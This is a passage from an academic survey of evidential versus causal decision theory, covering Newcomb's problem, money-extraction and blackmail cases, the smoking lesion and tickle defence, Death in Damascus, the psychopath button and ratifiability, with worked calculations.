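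One objection is that the evidentialist would do as well as the causalist if she could bind herself to a plan. Wells replies that the causalist can't bind herself either and still does better. Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which the causalist does better. He extracts four problems from the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reports the complaint as being that the two agents start in different situations, because one knows that she will later use EDT and the other that she will later use CDT.

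Weatherson doubts that one-boxers can consistently give this reply, because in Newcomb's problem, too, the follower of EDT expects a full box and the follower of CDT expects an empty one. If a difference in what the agents expect of themselves makes a comparison unfair, the original taunt is also unfair. This objection seems right, but it only works against someone who relies on the taunt. An evidentialist who doesn't can agree that neither comparison shows anything.

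Weatherson also constructs a game that avoids the complaint. A chooser sees a fair coin land and announces "up" or "down". A demon, who didn't see the coin but reliably predicts the chooser's strategy, then guesses how it landed. The chooser's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
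| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "up" on heads. On tails, a follower of EDT says "down". The demon has foreseen this and guesses correctly, so the follower of EDT gets 44 and averages 42 over both sides of the coin. A follower of Gallow's version of CDT also says "up" on tails. The announcement then gives the demon no information, so the demon guesses at random and the chooser averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127. When the coin has landed tails, both choosers have the same beliefs about what they would have done on heads, so those beliefs can't explain the difference.

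Weatherson's conclusion is that comparing average earnings is a poor way to choose between theories that judge acts by their future consequences, not that EDT is false. If we replace the 400 with any positive number below 60, EDT earns more on average than Gallow's theory, even though the theories differ only about what to do on tails, where that payoff can't occur.

### An offer that costs a causal theorist money

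Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem miss out on a million, but they don't hand money over. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, designed an offer on which a follower of CDT volunteers to lose. A seller has two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would *not* buy. Both of them think that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer's net gains are:

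| | Forecast: buys B1 | Forecast: buys B2 | Forecast: buys neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's credences that the forecast was "B1", "B2" and "neither". B1 contains $3 if the forecast was "B2" or "neither", which has probability p₂ + p₀. The probability that B2 contains $3 is p₁ + p₀. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. That box's contents have a causal value of at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50, and the box costs $1, so under CDT he should buy a box.

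But whichever box he buys, the chance that it contains money, given that he buys it, is only 0.25. On average he gets back $0.75 for his dollar, a loss of $0.25. EDT uses this calculation and recommends buying nothing. The follower of CDT accepts the same calculation once he has paid, because he then knows which box he chose.

An average loss may not impress a causal theorist, because the meaning of "expected" is part of the dispute. So Oesterheld and Conitzer add a stage that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer now treats his Tuesday purchase as one more event to predict, and he predicts a loss of $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. This is a Dutch book, a set of deals that an agent accepts and that together guarantee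 a loss.

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate, which weakens the reply a causal theorist might make that a good reasoner is unpredictable. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.20 instead of $3 in each box she fills. One box then has a causal value of at least $1.10, so the buyer still buys, but the box he chooses contains only $0.88 on average. Tossing a coin that the seller can't predict would protect him, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing it, and a seller who sees him toss it could empty both boxes.

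Others might defend the Monday payment by pointing out that all parties accept some changes of mind over time. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines her, a follower of CDT would pay to commit herself to taking one box, but without that commitment she takes both afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that this agent has lost her influence over the forecast by the time she chooses. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

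The remaining response is to revise CDT. One revision, ratifiability, requires that a choice still look best once the buyer has decided on it. Unless he can randomise unpredictably, none of his three options meets this requirement, so it doesn't help. Another revision has him follow on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday. This prevents the sure loss but makes no difference to the original offer, which involves only one decision. A more promising revision lets the buyer hold several probability distributions at once, one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and has him judge each act by the distribution that is worst for it. He then buys nothing, and in Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes.

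Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It is a weaker objection to taking both boxes. As the table shows, neither purchase dominates buying nothing, so the dominance argument gave the buyer no reason to buy. He bought because he averaged over a single set of credences about his own choice, and a two-boxer can give that up.

### The charge that EDT manages the news

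Causal theorists, for their part, object that EDT favors one-boxing for the wrong kind of reason. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes the one-boxer as reasoning that it would be good news to learn that one had left the $1,000 behind, because the million would then very probably be there.

1. EDT recommends whichever act would be the best news.
2. An act can be good news about something that it does nothing to bring about.
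3. It is irrational to choose an act because it would be good news about such a thing.
4. So EDT sometimes gives irrational advice.

Wells illustrates the charge with a variant in which the agent may look into the second box for free before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. A follower of EDT knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and that her doing so would be evidence that the second box is empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she expects $101,000 from looking and $900,000 from not looking, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to look.

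The evidentialist replies that step 3 just restates CDT. She wants the money, and the news matters to her only as a sign of whether she will get it. Leaving a doctor's letter unopened doesn't make anyone healthier, and EDT recommends this only if it is itself a sign of health. Wells concedes that in his variant, people who pay a small fee not to look do end up richer on average than people who look.

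That defence is harder to accept when managing the news costs money. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a program that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for her honesty can read the program's code. Suppose she finds out whether there is a scandal and then sends a demand for, say, $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Once the demand arrives, paying means that there is no scandal and the program loses $100 million, while refusing means that there is one and it loses $150 million, so EDT pays.

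Paying does not prevent a scandal. A program that would pay receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. A program that would refuse receives the demand only when there is a scandal, and its expected loss is $0.6 million.

An evidentialist can reply, as she did about the baseball bets, that among programs that have received the demand, those that pay lose less. She can add that before any demand arrives, EDT favours a commitment to refuse, because at that point the commitment is no evidence about the scandal. Both replies are true, but an agent who follows EDT would still pay in advance to keep itself from following EDT's later advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the same objection to CDT.

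### A causal theorist who takes one box

All of these arguments assume that CDT recommends taking both boxes, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn denies. As Neal reports his view, the agent has in effect already made her decision when the predictor examines her, even if she has never thought about the question, and thinking about it later only reveals a view she already held. If so, her decision comes before the forecast and can influence it. CDT holds fixed only what the agent doesn't influence, so the causal value of deciding on one box becomes r × $1,000,000, and CDT agrees with EDT.

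The argument depends on when people decide. Neal objects that they can reconsider in front of the boxes and reach a quite different conclusion. If that happens often, the forecast can't match the final choice very reliably. Spohn's account is therefore most plausible when the predictor is very accurate, because that accuracy suggests that something settled the choice early.

Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, reach one-boxing by a different argument. If declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to *have placed* the million in the box, CDT recommends declining the $1,000. They argue that the mere possibility of judging the causal facts this way creates a dilemma for causal theorists.

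### Which scenarios produce a real conflict

Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone could face the problem. In an August 2026 paper, Neal quotes Ahmed's remark that even a version with a 90% accurate predictor is science fiction. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz notes that Ahmed accepts only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma as realistic cases. Schwarz thinks that a suitable predictor is hard to find but unnecessary, because an agent faces Newcomb's problem as long as she believes that someone has predicted her choice.

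Neal sets out conditions a scenario must meet for the theories to conflict. The agent must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking could influence the forecast. She must play only once and care only about the money. The most demanding condition is that nothing she knows, including any inclination she notices while deliberating, may change how likely she thinks the forecast is to be right given each act. For example, if the predictor used only age, and she knew this and how people her age tend to choose, her own choice would give her no further evidence about the forecast, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does.

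Neal argues that a predictor who exploits ordinary statistical patterns among people could meet these conditions well enough, though only with moderate accuracy. In that case the theories conflict, and he thinks taking both boxes is clearly right. He argues that near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation, and CDT also recommends taking one box. On his analysis, the theories therefore don't conflict in the popular versions of the problem, where the predictor is nearly infallible.

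In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. Among Gardner's correspondents in the 1970s, more favoured taking one box than both.

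## Acts that reveal the agent's own state: the smoking cases and the tickle defence

Philosophers disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem, so it makes a poor counterexample to either theory. Critics of EDT have therefore looked for a case in which almost everyone agrees on the right act and EDT seems to recommend a different one. Their best candidates are medical and involve no predictor. Neal recounts one from Nozick's 1969 essay, in which someone who may carry a certain gene is deciding whether to go to graduate school. The gene makes people want an academic career and also gives them a terrible disease in middle age. Going to graduate school doesn't cause the disease, but it is a sign of the gene.

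### The smoking lesion

The most discussed medical case takes place in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. Smokers there still get lung cancer more often than other people, because a lesion causes both cancer and an urge to smoke. Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes Susan, who knows all this and prefers to smoke whether or not she will get cancer. Ahmed defends EDT, but he thinks it is clear that Susan should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees.

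To see what the theories recommend, suppose that half of a population of 1,000 people have the lesion. Among people with the lesion, 90% feel the urge to smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. Among people who feel the urge, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those who don't feel it. Cancer develops in 60% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it, whether or not they smoke.

| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers | Abstainers with the lesion |
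| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feel the urge | 450 | 405 | 50 | 45 |
| Don't feel it | 50 | 5 | 450 | 45 |
| Everyone | 500 | 410 | 500 | 90 |

Smoking is worth 10 to Susan and cancer costs her 100. Suppose for now that she has no idea whether she has the urge. The bottom row tells her that 82% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 18% of abstainers, so:

- P(cancer | smoke) = 0.82 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.51
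- P(cancer | abstain) = 0.18 × 0.6 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.19

This gives V(smoke) = 10 − 51 = −41 and V(abstain) = −19. Applied naively, EDT tells Susan to abstain.

CDT needs two dependency hypotheses: she gets cancer whatever she does, or she avoids it whatever she does. Her credence in the first is the overall cancer rate, 0.35, so U(smoke) = 10 − 35 = −25 and U(abstain) = −35. Smoking has the higher utility by 10, as it would at any other rate.

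For CDT, this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* turns a causal model of one into a model of the other just by renaming the variables, so that a predisposition to take both boxes becomes the lesion. An abstainer could tease smokers about their health, as one-boxers tease two-boxers about money. But a smoker with cancer can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own, which most people find convincing.

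Sjölander points out that statisticians would call the lesion a confounder, a common cause that creates an association between two things when neither affects the other. He also notes that if everyone followed EDT or CDT, and the lesion affected neither people's choice of theory nor their beliefs, it couldn't affect who smokes. In the invented numbers, everyone might enjoy smoking as much as Susan does, but some people smoke because they have a craving and others abstain because they don't. The correlation comes from people who don't decide by either theory, so it may not apply to someone who does.

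### What the urge already tells her

According to the tickle defence, it doesn't, at least if Susan knows her own mental states. The "tickle" is the urge, which she can feel before she chooses.

1. The lesion makes people smoke only by giving them an urge to smoke.
2. Susan knows whether she has the urge.
3. Among people who have it, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who don't. The same is true among people who lack it.
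4. So once Susan takes the urge into account, smoking gives her no further news about the lesion or about cancer.
5. Smoking is pleasant, so EDT tells her to smoke.

The table bears out the third step. Of the 450 smokers with the urge, 405 have the lesion, which is 90%. Of the 50 abstainers with the urge, 45 have it, which is also 90%. Therefore

P(cancer | smoke, urge) = P(cancer | urge) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55.

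For people without the urge, the corresponding figure is 0.15. The evidential values become:

| What Susan knows | V(smoke) | V(abstain) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She has the urge | 10 − 55 = −45 | −55 |
| She doesn't have the urge | 10 − 15 = −5 | −15 |

EDT now recommends smoking in both rows, by the same margin of 10 as CDT. Noticing the urge is evidence that raises her chance of cancer from 0.35 to 0.55, but she already has that evidence when she chooses, and abstaining won't lower that chance.

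The causal graph shows where the connection breaks:

```
smoking <--- urge <--- lesion ---> cancer
```

There is no arrow from smoking to cancer, so smoking can be evidence of cancer only by indicating the urge, which in turn indicates the lesion that causes cancer. Someone who observes only that Susan smokes can reason this way. Susan already knows whether she has the urge, so her smoking gives her no further evidence about cancer. The urge *screens off* smoking from cancer, meaning that the two are probabilistically independent given the urge.

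The smoking case has to include a link between feeling the urge to smoke and smoking. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) notes that the usual statement of the case leaves this link implicit. The paper assigns a utility of 1 to smoking and −1000 to cancer. If the link is included but the agent does not know whether they have the urge, evidential decision theory gives the naive verdict against smoking.

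Neal finds the defence a little too clever. He suspects that people reason causally when they judge that Susan should smoke, and that the talk of tickles came afterwards. He may be right about the psychology, but the case counts against EDT only if EDT gives the wrong advice, which it doesn't if Susan can feel the urge.

### Knowing all of one's beliefs and desires

Some common causes produce no sensation. In 1982 Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent doesn't need one, because she can use a full description of her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this description a metatickle.

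Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational agent to perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make it her best option. He also assumed that she believes this about herself. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) sets out what follows. Let T be the agent's complete beliefs and desires.

1. Given T, the cause makes no further difference to the act: P(smoke | T, lesion) = P(smoke | T, no lesion).
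2. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so P(lesion | T, smoke) = P(lesion | T, abstain).
3. Smoking is linked to cancer only through the lesion, so P(cancer | T, smoke) = P(cancer | T).

If the agent knows T, her credences already take it into account, and EDT agrees with CDT.

She may not know T when she starts to think. On Eells's account, she learns what she is inclined to do by deliberating. She notices that she leans towards smoking, takes this as evidence about her condition, recalculates the expected utilities and checks whether her inclination has changed. Richard Jeffrey gave a version that doesn't mention common causes. He held that the credences and desires that matter are the ones an agent has at the end of deliberation, since she acts on those, and that by then her act gives her no new evidence.

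Schwarz raises a difficulty about timing in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*: the agent has to learn of her desire to smoke while both acts are still open. Ahmed suggests that an agent who doesn't know about this desire will discover it by deciding to smoke. But if she has become certain that she will smoke, abstaining no longer has an evidential value. If she is only fairly confident, smoking may still be bad news.

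### Agents who don't know their own motives

With these payoffs, EDT can recommend abstaining even when Susan is nearly sure of her motives. Suppose she is 95% sure that she has the urge, and that her choice would be evidence about it at the rates in the first table. Abstaining would lower her credence in the urge to about 68%, and smoking would raise it to just over 99%. V(smoke) is then about −44.8 and V(abstain) about −42.1, so EDT recommends abstaining. If she is 97% sure instead, EDT recommends smoking.

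David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational people, who may be unable to tell how strong their desires are before they act. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that CDT is demanding too, since it requires credences about every relevant causal relationship, and that we should compare the best versions of the two theories. This seems a fair way to compare the theories as ideals, but it leaves Lewis's partly rational agent without usable advice from EDT.

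Schwarz goes further and denies that rationality requires self-knowledge. Ahmed suggests that an agent couldn't apply a decision rule without knowing her credences and utilities. Schwarz answers that decision theory only requires her to choose the act that is in fact best by her beliefs and desires, and that she could do so reliably while knowing nothing about them.

Ahmed also has an argument that needs less self-knowledge. As Schwarz reports it, Ahmed supposes that EDT recommends that Susan abstain. She then knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains, it will be for that reason. So if she abstains, she learns only that she responds to bad news as EDT recommends, which gives her no evidence about the lesion. But then smoking isn't worse news than abstaining, which contradicts the supposition.

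Schwarz replies with a more detailed version of the case, with a gene in place of the lesion. Everyone with the gene wants to smoke so badly that they would rather smoke and get cancer than abstain and stay healthy. People without it have at most a weak desire to smoke. Susan doesn't have the gene but doesn't know this, and she can't tell by introspection how strong her desire is. All carriers smoke, as both theories recommend for them, so if she abstains she can be sure that she isn't one. If half the population carries the gene and the cancer rates are as before, abstaining is worth −10 by her actual utilities. Smoking can't lower her credence that she has the gene below one half, so it is worth at most 10 − 35 = −25. EDT therefore recommends that she abstain, while CDT recommends that she smoke.

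Ahmed's argument doesn't apply to this case because Susan doesn't know that smoking is bad news for her. If she were a carrier, she would want to smoke even if it meant getting cancer. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the story is coherent. If it is, it's the strongest medical case against EDT, since nobody in it has to act irrationally. Its weak point is the assumption that Susan can't tell a mild liking from an overwhelming desire.

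### Causes that bypass motives

Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which the gene affects whether an *intention* to smoke leads to smoking. This adds an arrow to the graph from the gene straight to the act, and knowing the urge doesn't block that path. Suppose everyone in Susan's position has the urge and intends to smoke. Carriers always succeed, while non-carriers fail half the time, perhaps because they drop the cigarette. Smoking is then evidence of the gene even for someone who knows her desires perfectly.

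Ahmed replies that Susan is choosing only whether to *try* to smoke, because she doesn't fully control whether she smokes. If 90% of people with the urge are carriers, trying succeeds 95% of the time and gives her 9.5 on average, and her chance of cancer is 0.55 whether she tries or not, so EDT recommends trying. Schwarz, who otherwise criticises the defence, thinks this reply is right.

A lesion that affects how people decide is harder to deal with. In one such case, everyone knows the facts and has an equally strong desire to smoke, but 90% of people with the lesion reason their way to smoking, compared with 10% of people without it. Susan's desire gives her no evidence about whether she has the lesion, because everyone shares that desire. With the earlier cancer rates, V(smoke) is −45 and V(abstain) is −15.

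Eells and Ahmed both rejected this possibility. Eells argued that the cause can't influence which rule a rational person uses, because her training and whatever else makes her rational will outweigh it. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT recommend the same act for these people, so the lesion must make them smoke in some way other than by influencing which theory they follow.

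Neal answers Ahmed with a story in which there are no such people. In it, everyone once believed, wrongly, that smoking was correlated with cancer but didn't cause it. Some people smoked and others abstained, although they all had the same desires. Researchers later found that there really was a correlation. A randomised trial showed that smoking didn't cause cancer, and interviews found no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and abstainers. The remaining explanation is that the lesion affects how people reason. Neal replies to Eells that his argument requires everyone to have chosen the correct decision theory, and the debate over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people can be wrong about this for decades. He adds that Ahmed himself has argued, in discussing the Prisoner's Dilemma, that a common cause acting on how people deliberate can defeat the tickle defence.

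Ahmed's weaker argument doesn't help here either. It relied on the claim that learning how one responds to bad news is no evidence about the lesion, but in Neal's story it provides a great deal.

Susan might also consider which decision rule she uses. If she knows that she follows EDT, she already has some evidence that she lacks the lesion, and smoking may give her no further evidence about it. Under EDT, she should then smoke. But if other followers of EDT reasoned the same way, they would smoke too, so the abstainers in the story would have to be following some cruder rule. Neal doesn't explore such defences. He thinks that Susan should smoke because of the causal structure, whichever way the lesion works. He asks whether you would try to avoid cancer by acting irrationally if you noticed that people you consider rational get cancer more often than people you consider irrational.

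### Why Newcomb's problem remains

The players in Newcomb's problem all want money and have all heard the same rules, so an agent can't tell what the predictor forecast from knowing that she wants money. The defence would work if the predictor relied on a motive she could observe. Suppose it fills the box for everyone who enjoys gambling, and the agent knows this and knows that she enjoys gambling. The box is then full whatever she does, so taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000, taking one is worth $1,000,000, and EDT recommends taking both. But if the predictor is right about 90% of the gamblers who take one box and 90% of those who take both, knowing that she enjoys gambling doesn't change the expected values, which remain $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. Only the second kind of predictor meets Neal's condition on what the agent may know about herself.

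*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) alters the smoking case in the same way. An honest and all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she doesn't have it and won't. With the utilities used above, smoking is worth 10 − 60 = −50 and abstaining −10. EDT recommends abstaining, however well she knows her urges, because the lesion is now correlated with the choice itself.

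This lets an evidentialist smoke in the ordinary case and still take one box. She smokes because her act carries no news about cancer, and she takes one box because her act does carry news about the million. Neal, a causal theorist, thinks that the two cases deserve the same treatment, and he uses his "impersonal" variant as a bridge. In it, the predictor makes a single forecast for everybody, based on what most people in the population choose. The agent knows that the majority is 80% but not which way it goes. If she begins with even odds and considers herself typical, then her own choice matches the majority with probability

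0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

On EDT, taking one box is therefore worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. Yet everyone's second box has the same contents, so people who take both always get $1,000 more than people who take one. In this variant, the evidentialist can no longer argue that people who take one box end up richer, but she can still insist that her choice is her best evidence about the majority.

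A similar disagreement arises over a genetic test. John Pollock imagined that the predictor relies on a gene with a "one box" and a "two box" variant, and that a player can find out which she has. He thought it uncontroversial that she should take both boxes after either result, and inferred that she should also take both without the test. Ahmed replies that the test changes her problem, because afterwards her act is no longer a symptom of something she doesn't know. The result gives her the screening-off information that Susan got from her urge, and the evidentialist's case for taking one box depends on her not having it.

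Some defenders of EDT nevertheless think that self-knowledge leads it to take both boxes. Eells and Jeffrey both held this view. Brian Skyrms tested it with a model of deliberation in which the agent's credence x that she will take both boxes rises or falls according to which act currently has the higher evidential value. Let g be the difference between the probability of the million given one box and its probability given both. Then

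V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000g − 1,000,

so one box looks better as long as g is above 0.001. Skyrms let the correlation fade as the agent becomes sure of either act. For illustration, let g = 3.2x(1 − x). An agent who starts undecided, with x = 0.5, has g = 0.8 and moves towards one box. As she grows more certain, g shrinks, and at x ≈ 0.0003 the two acts have equal value and her deliberation stops. She is almost sure to take one box, and a correlation remains between her act and the million.

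Huttegger argues that she has no reason to stop there, since she could still learn more about herself. In his model, g continues to shrink as she thinks, however sure she is of either act. Once it falls below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, and she ends up certain that she will take both. He allows one exception. If she believes that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find out by reflection, g may never get small enough, and she may take one box. This exception fits the standard problem fairly well, because a predictor who remains accurate given everything the agent learns about herself must have access to something she lacks. Huttegger replies that such an agent doubts whether her own reasons determine what she does, which he regards as a special and uncomfortable position for anyone using a decision theory.

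EDT and CDT might still disagree in some problems even if the correlation disappeared completely. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) argues that deliberation of the kind Eells described needn't settle on the right act even then. *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) argues that ideal followers of EDT and CDT would still act differently in some Newcomb problems where no act dominates. Khan reaches a related result within Huttegger's framework. In Newcomb's problem, deliberation ends in taking both boxes however the conditional probabilities converge, but in some problems without a dominant act, the outcome depends on how they converge.

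## Choices that undermine themselves and the test of ratifiability

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes looks better by $1,000 to an agent who follows CDT, however confident she becomes that she will take both. In some other problems, becoming confident that she will choose one act gives her evidence that a different act would have better effects. CDT's recommendation then changes as she deliberates and may never settle on an act.

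### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper, which retells an old story. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death at his door. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. To turn this into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper suppose Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ahead based on reliable predictions. The man knows this, and he dies if and only if the book names the city he is in.

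Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the book be right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses. If p is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. He survives in either city only if the book names the other one, so:

- U(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 9 − 8p
- U(Damascus) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p

If he is sure that he will stay in Damascus, Aleppo is worth 9 and Damascus 1, and the values are reversed if he is sure that he will go. In either case, CDT recommends the city he has decided against.

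EDT gives both cities a value of 1, because he has a 10% chance of surviving in either. According to the article *Death in Damascus*, EDT treats him as doomed either way and recommends the city where his last days would be more comfortable.

*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) describes an asymmetric version with an incentive against travel. If travelling lowers the man's utility by 1, U(Aleppo) falls to 8 − 8p, and EDT recommends staying, which has an expected utility of 1 rather than 0. For CDT, Aleppo looks better when p is below 0.4375 and Damascus looks better when p is above it, so he still can't settle on either. The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's two-box offer is in a similar position, because he thinks whichever box he expects to buy is more likely to be empty.

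### The psychopath button

The man in Damascus has no safe option, but Paul, the agent in Andy Egan's psychopath button case, does. Egan published the case in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

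Say that not pressing is worth 0, and that pressing is worth 10 if Paul isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is. He thinks that 95% of people who would press are psychopaths, compared with 1% of those who wouldn't, and he gives himself a 2% chance of pressing. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0288, so

U(press) = 0.9712 × 10 − 0.0288 × 100 ≈ 6.8.

CDT recommends pressing. EDT uses the 95% instead, which gives V(press) = 0.5 − 95 = −94.5, and recommends not pressing. Egan and the people he consulted found pressing clearly irrational.

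Egan argues that CDT makes an agent hold fixed her *initial* views about what would cause what, and so can endorse an act that she confidently expects to make things worse. Armendt replies using another of Egan's cases. Mary is considering shooting her rival, and she knows that a lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Hitting him is worth 10, missing −10 and not shooting 0. At first she doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit, and CDT recommends shooting. If this recommendation makes her expect to shoot, she should then think that she probably has the lesion and would miss, so CDT now recommends not shooting. Armendt says that CDT requires an agent to use her *current* beliefs, and that Egan combines a recommendation from one moment with beliefs from the next.

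This answers the charge that CDT tells people to do what they expect to be harmful, but it doesn't vindicate the intuition that Paul should refrain. As Paul becomes confident that he won't press, he gets evidence that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing looks better again. Armendt accepts this and doubts that refraining is uniquely rational, because the intuition comes from following the deliberation for one step and then stopping without giving a reason.

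Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, also thinks that Egan's cases have little force, arguing that they refute CDT only if the familiar Newcomb problems already do. Schwarz thinks the button case is more important because it shows a connection between rational choice and rational credence. What Paul should do depends on what he may rationally believe about himself while deciding.

### Jeffrey's test

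In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey required a choice to be *ratifiable*, which means roughly that it is still the best act supposing one has chosen it. According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Newcomb's problem had convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest evidential value isn't always the right one, but he wanted to handle such cases within his own framework, without adding causal notions.

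To state this exactly, we need the causal expected utility of an act B on the supposition that the agent has decided on A:

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K)

An act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every available act B. The agent updates her credences about the dependency hypotheses as if she had decided on A, and then compares all her acts using those credences. (Skyrms conditions on the act itself rather than on the decision, which makes no difference if she always does what she decides.)

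U(A | A) equals V(A), so the left side of the test is the act's evidential value. The right side is causal, since it measures the value of what B would bring about with the evidence from A held fixed. Skyrms points out that computing it requires picking out states that lie outside the agent's influence, which takes causal judgement, so Jeffrey's test relies on the causal notions he had hoped to avoid.

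With a 90% accurate predictor in the first three problems and the earlier numbers for Paul, the test gives:

| Problem | Decision | U of that act, given the decision | U of the other act, given the decision | Ratifiable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | One box | 900,000 | 901,000 | No |
| | Both boxes | 101,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Damascus | Aleppo | 1 | 9 | No |
| | Damascus | 1 | 9 | No |
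| Damascus, travel costs 1 | Aleppo | 0 | 9 | No |
| | Damascus | 1 | 8 | No |
| Psychopath button | Press | −94.5 | 0 | No |
| | Don't press | 0 | 8.9 | No |

EDT recommends the decision with the higher figure in the third column. Someone who adds Jeffrey's requirement to EDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is the only ratifiable act. In the other three problems no option is ratifiable, so the requirement rules out even Paul's safe option.

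Skyrms proves that pursuing a ratifiable act can't lead an agent astray by CDT's standard, under two conditions. The act has to stay ratifiable right up to the moment she performs it, and the probabilities of the states given each act have to change continuously as she deliberates. He also proves a lemma about self-knowledge. Suppose an agent knows that she will end up maximising causal expected utility, and knows which act she will choose in response to anything she might learn before then. She must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. (For several players, this lemma is a step on the way to correlated equilibrium.)

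In Newcomb's problem, such an agent must therefore be certain from the start that she will take both boxes. She can't exist in Death in Damascus, because there is no ratifiable act for her to be certain of. Skyrms makes this point with a "mean demon" who punishes whichever act he foresaw, with a penalty of 50 for one act and 100 for the other. So assuming this kind of self-knowledge can contradict the decision problem.

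### Deliberation as a process

If no act passes the test, one can still ask where an agent's thinking would lead. Skyrms, and after him Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, model deliberation as a series of changes in the agent's beliefs about what she will do. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent works out the causal expected utility of each act from her current beliefs.
2. She raises the probability of acts that look better than the status quo, which is the average of those utilities weighted by how likely she currently thinks she is to perform each act.
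3. She adjusts her credences about the states to match, keeping the probability of each state given each act as it was.

She repeats this until the second step changes nothing, and the point where this happens is a fixed point, or equilibrium, of her deliberation.

Many rules for the size of the adjustment fit this description. In the Damascus problem with a travel cost, suppose the man starts with a credence of p = 20% that he will go to Aleppo. In each round he adds a tenth of U(Aleppo) − U(Damascus) to p, which lowers p if the difference is negative.

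| Round | p, his credence that he will go to Aleppo | His credence that the book names Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.260 | 6.40 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.564 | 3.36 | 5.64 |
| 2 | 0.352 | 0.382 | 5.18 | 3.82 |
| 3 | 0.489 | 0.491 | 4.09 | 4.91 |
| 4 | 0.407 | 0.425 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Fixed point | 0.4375 | 0.450 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

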